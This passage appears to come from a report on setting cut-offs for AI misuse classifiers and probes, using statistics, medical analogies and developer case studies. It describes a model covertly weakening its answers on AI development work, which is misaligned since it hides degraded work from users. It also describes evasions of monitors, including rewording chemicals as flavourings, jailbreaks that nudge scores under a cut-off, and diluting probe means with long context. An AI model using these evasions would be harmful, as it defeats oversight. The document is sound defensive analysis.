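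Choosing by F1 also gives a bad cut-off when the share of harmful cases in the test set differs from the share in live traffic. If half the test conversations were harmful, the best F1 would be 0.93, at a cut-off of 1.46. In live traffic, that cut-off would flag about 73,000 harmless conversations a day.

### A fixed false-positive rate

The rule in the standard deception-probe experiment was to fix the false-positive rate at 1% and accept whatever detection rate resulted. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests, justifies this rule. Among all methods that flag at most a given share of harmless cases, including methods that use no cut-off, none catches more harmful cases than flagging every case whose likelihood ratio exceeds a constant k, with k chosen to use up the permitted share.

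The likelihood-ratio rule detects at least as large a share of harmful cases as any other rule within the same false-positive allowance. At scores where only the likelihood-ratio rule raises an alarm, harmful cases are more than k times as dense as harmless ones, and at scores where only the other rule does, they are at most k times as dense. Summed over all scores, the likelihood-ratio rule's advantage in detection rate is therefore at least k times its false-positive rate minus the other rule's. That difference cannot be negative, because the likelihood-ratio rule uses the whole allowance and the other rule cannot exceed it.

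The lemma supports a cut-off on the score only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. It does in the invented service, but for the second monitor the ratio falls until the score reaches −1 and then rises, so an ideal rule would also flag extremely low scores. The gain would be negligible here, but a probe whose harmful cases scored either very high or very low would need a rule other than a single cut-off.

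The lemma also doesn't determine which false-positive rate to allow. Under the cost rule, a limit of 1% is right if a miss is about 840 times as bad as a false alarm, and a limit of 0.1% is right if it is about 85 times as bad. A developer who tightens the limit from 1% to 0.1% is therefore treating a miss as about a tenth as bad as before, relative to a false alarm, probably without thinking of it that way. If attacks became ten times as common, the cost rule would lower the cut-off, but a fixed false-positive rate would leave it unchanged.

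Setting the cut-off at a fixed false positive rate requires only harmless examples, which are plentiful, and it controls the number of alarms, which matters when there are few reviewers. It also does not require the base rate of attacks, which is hard to estimate for a service that has caught few of them.

Put side by side, the rules cover almost the whole range of possible policies for one monitor and one stream of traffic:

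| Rule, in the invented service | Cut-off | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden, corner, equal error rates | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% | 9,999 |
| Lowest cost, if a miss costs 1,000 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 1,000 |
| Fixed rate of 1% | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | about 840 |
| Fixed rate of 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | about 85 |
| Highest F1 | 3.88 | 0.005% | 19% | about 8 |
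| Fewest errors in total | 4.57 | 0.0002% | 6% | 1 |

### Why AUROC cannot settle the matter

AUROC describes the whole curve, so it doesn't change with the cut-off and can't be used to choose one. The monitor with the higher AUROC also isn't always the better one. The invented service's first monitor has an AUROC of 0.98, and the second, whose harmful scores are widely spread, has 0.91. At a 1% false-positive rate, the first catches 75% of harmful cases and the second 63%. The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 0.14%, below which the second catches more. It catches 48% against 46% at a rate of 0.1%, and 36% against 24% at 0.01%. Measurements of real monitors have also found high AUROCs alongside low detection rates.

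Cook's *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* similarly argues that AUROC may not be the best measure for models that predict future risk or sort people into risk categories.

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve over a limited range of false-positive rates. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average detection rate there. Between 0 and 1%, the first monitor averages 63% and the second 57%, but between 0 and 0.1%, the first averages 36% and the second 43%. Partial AUROC leaves out the irrelevant part of the curve, but which monitor scores higher depends on where the developer ends the range. Wynants and colleagues add that it doesn't account for how serious false positives are relative to false negatives, and that the same range of false-positive rates may correspond to different ranges of risk for two models.

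In 2009 the statistician David Hand raised a deeper objection, that comparing AUROCs judges each monitor by a different view of how bad an attack is, even when the attacks are the same. AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. Each point on the curve is the best choice for some cost ratio, meaning how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm, so AUROC also averages over cost ratios, with weights that depend on the monitor's own scores. In the invented service, half the weight falls on cut-offs below 0, which make sense only if a miss is more than about 900,000 times as bad as a false alarm. For a weaker monitor whose harmful scores average 2, the same half of the weight falls on cost ratios above about 74,000. Hand proposed the H measure instead, which averages over one fixed distribution of cost ratios for every classifier.

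Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in 2011 that the inconsistency comes from assuming that operators always choose the cut-off that minimises expected loss for their misclassification costs. If the cut-off is instead drawn at random from the scores, regardless of those costs, expected loss is a linear function of AUROC, and the weighting of costs is the same for every classifier. The mathematics is sound, but a company guarding against cyberattacks is unlikely to choose its cut-off at random. A simpler defence of AUROC is that it measures ranking, which doesn't depend on costs, so researchers can reasonably use it to check whether a probe has picked up any signal. Even without Hand's objection, AUROC is a poor guide for operators because performance at strict cut-offs barely affects it.

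### Testing a cut-off on the data that chose it

All these calculations used known bell curves. A developer has only a sample, so a search for the best cut-off will partly fit chance features of that sample. Ewald (2006) and Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (2008), warned that medical studies that choose a cut-off this way can overstate a test's accuracy. *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all* calls this problem threshold overfitting.

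A worthless monitor shows how large the effect can be. Suppose harmful and harmless scores come from the same distribution, so that the true value of J is zero everywhere. A developer scores n examples of each kind and keeps the cut-off with the highest J. Every ordering of the 2n scores is equally likely, so the average result can be calculated exactly. It is

(4ⁿ/C − 1)/(2n)

where C is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. With 20 examples of each kind, the detection rate appears to be 17 percentage points above the false-positive rate. With 100 of each the illusion is 8 points, and with 500 it is still 4. A monitor that works has less room to look better than it is, but the bias can still matter when harmful examples are few.

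The cut-off itself also varies from sample to sample. *Data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates* (2021) used a database of 13,255 people, built to study how accurately the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale questionnaire identifies depression. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, from 100 to 1,000 people, and chose the cut-off with the highest Youden index in each sample. The chosen cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 points in samples of 100 people and from 6 to 16 in samples of 200. Because every sample came from the same database, these differences were due to chance.

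Cut-offs vary between studies because of differences in population as well as chance. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* reviewed published thresholds for three measurements used to judge the outlook of heart patients. The thresholds conflicted almost entirely because the studies' patients had different average values. A threshold picked for its statistical significance tended to follow the sample average and had nothing to do with the best point for deciding on treatment. Two teams could likewise choose different cut-offs for the same probe if one tested it on harder conversations than the other.

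The usual remedy is to choose the cut-off on one part of the data and measure its error rates on another. This removes the optimistic bias from the reported rates, but the cut-off is as unstable as before and both samples are smaller. Fixing the false-positive rate avoids part of the problem. Only harmless examples then determine the cut-off, so choosing it does not inflate the detection rate measured on harmful examples.

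### Decision curves

The cost rule needs a ratio of costs, and the people who build a monitor often don't know which ratio its users would choose. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed evaluating a medical model over a range of ratios. Their method starts from the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor or patient would act. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this threshold as L/(L + P), where P is the profit of treating a sick person and L is the loss of treating a healthy one. Someone who would accept up to nine needless treatments to treat one sick patient has a threshold of 10%.

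The threshold probability then does two jobs. It decides which cases count as positive, and it sets the exchange rate between the two kinds of result. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula, which in the notation for monitors is

net benefit = πd − (1 − π)f × w

where w is the odds at the threshold probability, or A/M. The result is in units of correct alarms per case, after subtracting what the false alarms cost. A decision curve plots it against the threshold probability, along with two policies that need no model at all, acting on everyone and acting on no one.

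Each entry uses the best cut-off for its row. Multiplying an entry by 1,000,000 gives the net number of harmful conversations caught per day at the invented service.

| A miss costs this many false alarms | First monitor (AUROC 0.98) | Second monitor (AUROC 0.91) | Alarm on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 28 | −99,890 |
| 100 | 37 | 39 | −9,899 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 54 | −900 |
| 10,000 | 87 | 71 | about 0 |

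A company that can afford only a few reviewers, and so considers a miss as bad as 10 false alarms, gets twice as much benefit from the second monitor as from the first. A company that considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms is better off with the first. Comparing the monitors by AUROC, or at any single operating point, would not have identified the better choice for both companies.

Decision curves also help when a model's probabilities are wrong. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One has the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but is somewhat miscalibrated, so AUROC and calibration favour different models. Net benefit combines both effects on one scale.

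The standard version of this method uses the threshold probability as the cut-off on the model's output, which assumes that the output is a probability. A probe's score rarely is, so a developer would have to either convert it to a probability first or search for the cut-off with the highest net benefit at each cost ratio and check the result on fresh data. The base rate must also come from live traffic, because false alarms are scarce in a benchmark where half the examples are harmful, and almost any monitor will seem worth having.

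### No cut-off for every user

Wynants and colleagues argue that a threshold is not part of a prediction model, and that no threshold is best for every user. Reasonable-looking thresholds can give very different results, as their data on ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that a tumour is malignant, show. In these data, 41% of the tumours were malignant. A threshold of 6%, chosen by weighing the harm of missed cancers against that of false alarms, catches 98% of cancers and correctly clears 61% of benign tumours. A threshold of 31%, which gives the fewest errors in these data, catches 88% and clears 85%. A threshold of 41%, equal to the share of malignant tumours, catches 83% and clears 88%.

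If a model's probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 50% produces the fewest errors, since patients above it are more likely than not to have cancer. The search instead found 31%, which suggests that ADNEX somewhat understated the risks in this group or that chance moved the result. A purely statistical criterion combines these effects with the weights it implicitly gives to missed cancers and false alarms, and the user sees only the resulting threshold.

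Wynants and colleagues argue that thresholds should vary with the consequences of acting. Surgery should require a higher risk than a scan. Where patients wait a long time for a specialist, a false positive does more harm because it also delays somebody who is really ill. Patients and doctors value outcomes differently, and official bodies disagree too. In 2013 two American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and a national task force later set a higher threshold. Wynants and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report performance at several thresholds within a plausible range. To find the range, they suggest asking people for the smallest and largest number of false positives they would accept for one true positive.

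The authors accept that emergencies still need a ready-made rule, because there is no time to deliberate. Monitoring is often similar, since a service that blocks replies has to decide in a fraction of a second. But users can decide in advance how serious false alarms and misses would be, once for each use of the monitor. The same probe might reasonably have a high cut-off where an alarm closes a customer's account and a low one where it only triggers another automatic check. A developer who publishes a probe with a single built-in cut-off makes that decision for users without knowing how serious each error would be for them.

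### Fixed values such as 0.4 or 0.6

Whether a round-number cut-off is sensible, such as 0.4 for a sensitive application or 0.6 for a tolerant one, depends on what the score means. If the invented service's scores were accurate probabilities of harm, a cut-off of 0.4 would imply that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the monitor would catch about 8% of harmful conversations. A cut-off of 0.6 would imply that a miss is less bad than a false alarm, and the monitor would catch 4%. If the same scores came instead from a probe trained on data that were half harmful, a cut-off of 0.4 would catch 95% and raise 86,000 false alarms a day, and 0.6 would catch 91% and raise 51,000. The share of harmful examples in the training data matters much more than the choice between 0.4 and 0.6, and it can't be worked out from the cut-off.

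*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) gives cost ratios for checking such values. The paper studies detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. It treats missing a piece of unfaithful reasoning as 3 times as bad as a false alarm in educational assessment, 5 times in scientific verification, 10 times in content moderation and 20 times in real-time monitoring. It also lets the detector pass uncertain cases to a person. If the detector had to decide every case itself, and its scores were accurate probabilities, the cost rule would flag reasoning with more than a 25%, 17%, 9% and 5% chance of being unfaithful, respectively.

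Their detector gives high scores to faithful reasoning, the reverse of a suspicion score, so for the four uses it would have to flag everything scoring below 0.75, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.95 respectively. Cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6 are too low for all four. An operator who lowered the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.4 to catch more unfaithful reasoning would catch less.

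## How AI developers have placed their cut-offs

Explicit cost ratios like those in *SIFT* are rare outside research papers. When AI companies explain why a classifier blocks as much as it does, they tend to describe the harm of each error in words, calling a missed attack potentially catastrophic and a false alarm frustrating. Anthropic has given one of the more detailed accounts, for Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. It changed the model's safeguards twice over the next two months.

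### The safety margin

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that stop it from answering requests that look dangerous. A weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead.

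According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. Anthropic expected the larger margin to let fewer harmful requests through, and accepted the extra false alarms so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

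The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get a request only slightly past the classifier, so with a wide margin the attacker gets something that was probably harmless anyway. In the invented service, a trick that lowers every harmful conversation's score by 1 would reduce detection at the 2.33 cut-off from 75% to 37%. To keep catching 75% despite the trick, the operator would have to lower the cut-off to 1.33 and flag 9% of harmless conversations instead of 1%.

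In biology, Anthropic went further and blocked almost all queries at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier. The broad block left biologists little worse off than a delay would have, since they would have had only a weaker model either way. Sending a request to another model also does less harm than refusing it, and under the lowest-cost rule, less harmful false alarms justify a lower cut-off.

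Anthropic doesn't disclose how it widened the margin. It may have lowered a cut-off. Anthropic says that it can adjust the margin's size, and its diagram shows a boundary sliding along a line from benign to harmful requests, as a cut-off would. But it could have got the same result by labelling borderline requests as harmful in the training data.

### What users noticed

Tech Jack Solutions reported that, in Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions on average fell back to the weaker model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic and a 23% increase in computation limited the deployment of an earlier Anthropic system. The fallback and refusal rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and is counted if even one of them causes a fallback. Still, Anthropic was probably accepting many more false alarms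 than before.

The average also hides large differences between users. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18%. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers, so the safeguards must have intercepted roughly two in five questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% overall, which implies that they diverted about 15% of the tasks. The figure of "fewer than 5% of sessions" is therefore a poor guide for users who do similar work.

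The angriest complaints at launch were about a much rarer intervention, in which Fable 5 would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, which describes its safety tests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers accused the company of secret sabotage, and by the next day it had apologised and decided to make the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

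The low rate offered little reassurance because nobody could tell whether a disappointing answer was among the 0.03%. Hiding an intervention also makes it harder for the developer to learn about false alarms, since users can't report what they don't see. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its visible safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

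### Suspension and a new cyber classifier

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

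Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work that the classifiers block out of caution, which, if correct, means the margin worked as intended.

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the reported technique, and restored access on July 1. The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but this is weak evidence about other attacks, because Anthropic trained it to stop this one. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The original miss put the public in little danger, but it led to the product being unavailable for nearly three weeks. A developer that expects such consequences has reason to set a lower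 cut-off than the danger to the public would justify.

### The August change in biology

On August 7 Anthropic announced that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, its written rules on what to block and allow, and consulted internal and external experts about the changes. It then retrained the classifier on new data generated from those rules. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results should now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

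A diagram in the announcement shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end, as it would if Anthropic had only raised a cut-off. But that alone would have reduced detection. In the invented service, cutting false positives by 85%, from 5% to 0.75%, requires raising the cut-off from 1.64 to 2.43, which lowers detection from 91% to 71%. To keep detection at 91%, retraining would also have to raise the average harmful score from 3 to about 3.8.

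Rewriting the rules could also reduce fallbacks without making the classifier better at telling requests apart. For example, a question about lab results that the old rules prohibited is allowed under the new ones. The 85% could combine all of these effects, and separating them would require measuring the detection rate on the same harmful requests before and after. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no figure.

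| Change to Fable 5, 2026 | Cut-off or retraining | False alarms reported | Detection reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: wider margin | Not disclosed | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | In words only |
| July: cyber | Retrained | More in routine coding, no rate | Over 99%, for one technique |
| August: biology | Rules rewritten, then retrained | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | In words only |

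OpenAI has followed a similar sequence with other safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes how OpenAI's new models often launch under stricter policies, which the company adjusts as it learns how people use them. Starting strict is sensible when false alarms can be corrected later but serious misuse can't be undone. After launch, however, users complain about false alarms while successful attackers keep quiet, so a developer that responds mainly to complaints will tend to loosen its safeguards unless outsiders, such as the Amazon researchers, report attacks that got through.

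### OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images, including material that nobody has identified before. It built the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of CSAM. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which describes how a model works, how the developer tested it and where it performs badly.

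OpenAI compared the launch version with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the new version would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag was about twice as likely to be correct, since the same number of correct alarms among 52% as many flags gives 1.9 times the precision. Because detection stayed roughly constant, the fall in false alarms means that the new classifier is better at separating abusive images from the rest. Anthropic's 85% figure isn't enough to establish this without a detection rate.

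Precision on live traffic can be very different from precision in a test. ROOST, which makes Coop, a free tool for reviewing flagged content, says in its announcement *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the card explains why. The base rate alone can change precision greatly, because abusive images are usually much rarer among real uploads than in a test set.

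Results from companies that tried OpenAI's classifier early also varied. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. Part of that difference must come from what each company measured, because fal counted confirmed images among high-confidence flags only and invideo AI counted bans.

A single cut-off can also protect some children less than others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the card's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

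If the scores in every group follow bell curves of the same width, the images tagged as Black score 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations lower on average. Lowering the cut-off for all images would close some of the gap in protection, but it would also flag many more harmless images. Bringing detection for this group up to 84.5% would require lowering the cut-off by at least 0.73 standard deviations, and a classifier that had flagged 1% of harmless images would then flag about 5.5%. If the data allow it, the better remedy is to find out why the scores are lower and retrain the classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues ask OpenAI to investigate the cause. They also note that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, since their developers publish no model cards.

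### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

The Fable 5 classifiers act while the user waits. Anthropic also runs a monitor that sends alarms to staff, which *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced in October. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude generates a few tokens indicating whether a request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. The extra work is small because the model has already processed the conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts it at less than 2% of the computation.

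On Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, including 94% of the high-priority ones. These detection rates could not have been predicted from the false-positive limit alone. Across four models, detection at the same 1% rate ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which can itself be wrong. Suppose the stronger classifier caught all 100 of the invented service's daily harmful conversations but also flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 1,100 conversations, 1,000 of them harmless. A monitor that agreed on 78% of these would miss 242, which could in principle include all 100 harmful ones. The 94% figure for high-priority conversations makes such an extreme case unlikely, but the true detection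 rate could still be well above or below 78%. Harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed are left out of the calculation unless self-assessment catches them, in which case they count as false positives.

Anthropic uses self-assessment to flag accounts for review rather than to block replies. When it tried blocking, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker learns which wording failed and can try another. The system groups flags by organisation each night, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. One such investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. A false alarm takes up staff time and intrudes on users' privacy but doesn't interrupt their work, so the right cut-off may differ from a blocking classifier's even if both detect the same harm.

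Anthropic may also temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules. This is consistent with the lowest-cost rule, which lowers the cut-off when harm is more common, as it is in these users' conversations. If one in 100 of a user's conversations is harmful instead of one in 10,000, and a miss is still as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best cut-off in the invented service falls from 2.27 to 0.73. At 0.73, the monitor would flag 23% of that user's harmless conversations, which is a good reason to make the measure temporary.

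### How many alarms people can read

When a person reviews every alarm, the number of reviewers limits how low the cut-off can be. Suppose a reviewer at the invented service needs five minutes per conversation and so reads 96 in an eight-hour day. A cut-off of 3.09 produces about 1,050 alarms a day, enough work for 11 reviewers, and catches 46 harmful conversations. A cut-off of 2.33 produces about 10,075 alarms a day, enough work for 105 reviewers, and catches 75. Catching each additional harmful conversation takes roughly three days of a reviewer's work. A company that hires only 11 reviewers in effect treats a miss as about 85 times as bad as a false alarm.

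Companies do not necessarily read everything they flag. An Anthropic researcher monitoring the company's coding agents read about 20 full transcripts a week. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers about 133 million exchanges, mostly open-ended conversations, that Anthropic's blocking classifiers had not run on. Anthropic ended up with 1,197 flagged transcripts. Staff read 62 of these, plus 30 chosen at random.

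OpenAI gives an organisation access to its image classifier only if the organisation has a way to check flagged images and report them. This doesn't guarantee that the organisation will have enough reviewers for the cut-off it chooses, and ROOST recommends using the information in the model card to plan for them.

Reviewers may also do worse as false alarms accumulate, a problem that hospitals call alarm fatigue. For a study published in 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every bedside-monitor alarm in the adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 patients, with an average of 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

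Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital to study how frequent alarms affect them. In their 2015 results, 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms nurses had heard in the previous two hours, the more slowly they responded. The study was observational, so busy shifts could explain part of the delay. The results also may not apply to people reading transcripts at a desk, whose job differs from that of a nurse who walks to a bedside.

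Even so, a modest effect of this kind could cancel the benefit of a lower cut-off. In the invented service, lowering the cut-off from 3.09 to 2.33 sends reviewers 75 harmful conversations instead of 46, but gives them ten times as much to read. If the extra reading made them miss two-fifths of the harmful conversations they would otherwise have recognised, they would find no more than before. A developer can test for this by slipping known harmful examples into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

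Companies that defend computer networks also have limited time to review alerts. Momeni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security*, observe that security teams still rely heavily on fixed rules, which are so rigid that they produce many false positives or false negatives. They propose deliberately loosening the rules and then applying a machine-learning classifier, so that people don't have to review everything that passes the low first cut-off.

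### What developers leave out

Anthropic's three posts on the Fable 5 safeguards give no cut-offs, no base rates for harmful requests and no estimate of how many false alarms the company would accept to stop one attack. They also don't identify the data it used to set the cut-offs. Some of this secrecy is defensible. For example, a base rate would reveal roughly how much misuse the company knows about, and an exact cut-off could help attackers who have a similar classifier to practise on.

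But without these figures, nobody outside the company can judge whether a false-positive rate is reasonable. In the invented service, where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a 5% false-positive rate is right if a miss is about 6,500 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 1,000 were harmful, the same rate would be right if a miss were about 650 times as bad. A reader who knows only the 5% can't tell how much worse the company considered a miss to be, or whether it compared the two errors.

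Outsiders can measure some of the false alarms. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and counted how often the classifier blocked them, with Opus 4.8 as a comparison. The write-up warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model, so a rate measured one week may not hold the next.

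## Counting alarms and certifying a false-positive rate

Anthropic counted Fable 5's fallbacks per session, while the outside test with MMLU counted blocks per question. Anyone who sets a cut-off also has to choose the unit for counting alarms (the alarm unit), which may be a token, a message, a conversation, a task or a user.

### From one message to a whole conversation

Suppose that a monitor flags 5% of harmless messages and that its errors on different messages are independent. The chance that it flags none of the ten messages in a harmless conversation is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it raises at least one false alarm in the other 40% of such conversations. For a false-positive rate of p per message and n messages,

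false-positive rate per conversation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% per message, the rate per conversation is 23% for five messages and 64% for twenty.

Errors on different messages in a real conversation are rarely independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives bounds that hold under any dependence. If each of n messages has a false-positive rate of p, the rate per conversation is between p and np (or 100%, if np is larger). It equals p if a conversation that triggers one false alarm triggers one on every message, and np if no conversation triggers more than one. For ten messages at 5% each, the range is 5% to 50%. If those ten scores follow a bell curve and any two have a correlation of 0.3, the rate is about 31%.

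Testing the monitor on more single messages would not narrow that range. The developer has to measure false alarms on whole conversations, or on whatever unit an alarm affects. The conversation is a sensible unit if an alarm sends it to a reviewer, but the user is a better one if an alarm can close an account. If each harmless conversation has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, a harmless user with 100 independent conversations a month has a 63% chance of at least one alarm that month.

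The unit also determines the monitor's input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who had a model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that its answer looked innocent without the question. Anthropic's researchers therefore switched to classifiers that judge the answer together with the preceding conversation, and set the cut-off to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

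Counting false alarms and detections in different units can make a monitor look better than it is. *AgentDecept* counted false alarms per turn but detections per record, which favours the monitor because a long record offers many chances for a detection.

### Ways to combine scores

A monitor that scores tokens or messages needs a rule that turns those scores into one score per alarm unit. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several rules for token scores, including the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, and the highest average over any short run of neighbouring tokens. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes compromises such as the softmax probe, a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more.

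Which rule works best depends on how the harm is distributed:

| Rule | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Harm throughout the text | A few harmful tokens hardly move it |
| Maximum | Harm in one place | One freak score flags the whole text |
| Highest average over a short window | Harm in one passage | Weak signs scattered across the text |
| Running sum with resets (CUSUM) | Mild suspicion that starts partway and persists | A single weak sign, or weak signs with long gaps |

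Averaging a probe's scores over a sliding window is a compromise between taking their mean and taking their maximum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does this during training because otherwise one token with a spuriously high activation could flag a whole exchange.

Kramár and colleagues showed how much the rule matters when prompts get longer. They used short prompts to choose cut-offs for their cyberattack probes, with an error measure that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They then tested the probes on harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and on attacks surrounded by large amounts of code.

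| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maxima (three versions) | 0 to 0.4% | 7.8%, 44% and 82% |
| Highest rolling mean, weighted by attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The exponential moving average in the second row is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, so it reacts to just a few tokens. It flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

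Arithmetic explains most of this pattern. Suppose that token scores are independent and a cut-off on the maximum flags 1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens is 900 times as long, so the monitor would flag it with probability 1 − 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or 99.99%. The real rates are lower, perhaps because the scores of neighbouring tokens depend on each other. A cut-off on the mean can instead miss harmful prompts, because a hundred harmful tokens among 900,000 make up only about 0.01% of the tokens averaged. Training on long prompts also helped, but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

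Averages can also miss conversations in which every message is mildly suspicious. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, considers software that searches messages for suspicious phrases and blocks a conversation at a score of 0.7. If four messages each score 0.5, their weighted average is 0.5 whatever the weights, and it is still 0.5 after twenty such messages. Corll instead takes the highest message score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that contain a suspicious phrase, and bonuses for varied, escalating or repeated attempts. The four-message conversation then scores 0.95.

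This formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. But Corll built nearly all the attacks by combining sentences from single-message attacks, and the formula caught no attacks in two other datasets where the attackers used innocent wording.

The fault that Corll identifies comes more from using one cut-off for every length than from averaging. Random error in an average shrinks as messages accumulate, so the cut-off can be lower. In the earlier example of ten messages with independent scores, a 1% false-positive rate requires a cut-off of 2.33 for one message, 0.74 for the average of ten, and 0.52 for the average of twenty. With the right cut-off for ten messages, the average works as well as the sum, because the sum is just ten times the average.

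### Running sums

Adding up all the scores works less well when a conversation turns harmful partway through, because the harmless beginning contributes only noise. Suppose only the last five of the ten messages are harmful. A cut-off on the total, still at 1% false positives, catches 23% of these conversations. Adding up just the last five scores would catch 46% at the same false-positive rate, but this requires knowing where the harm began.

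CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that Page published in 1954. It tries to recover some of that difference. After each message with score sₜ, the monitor updates a running total:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

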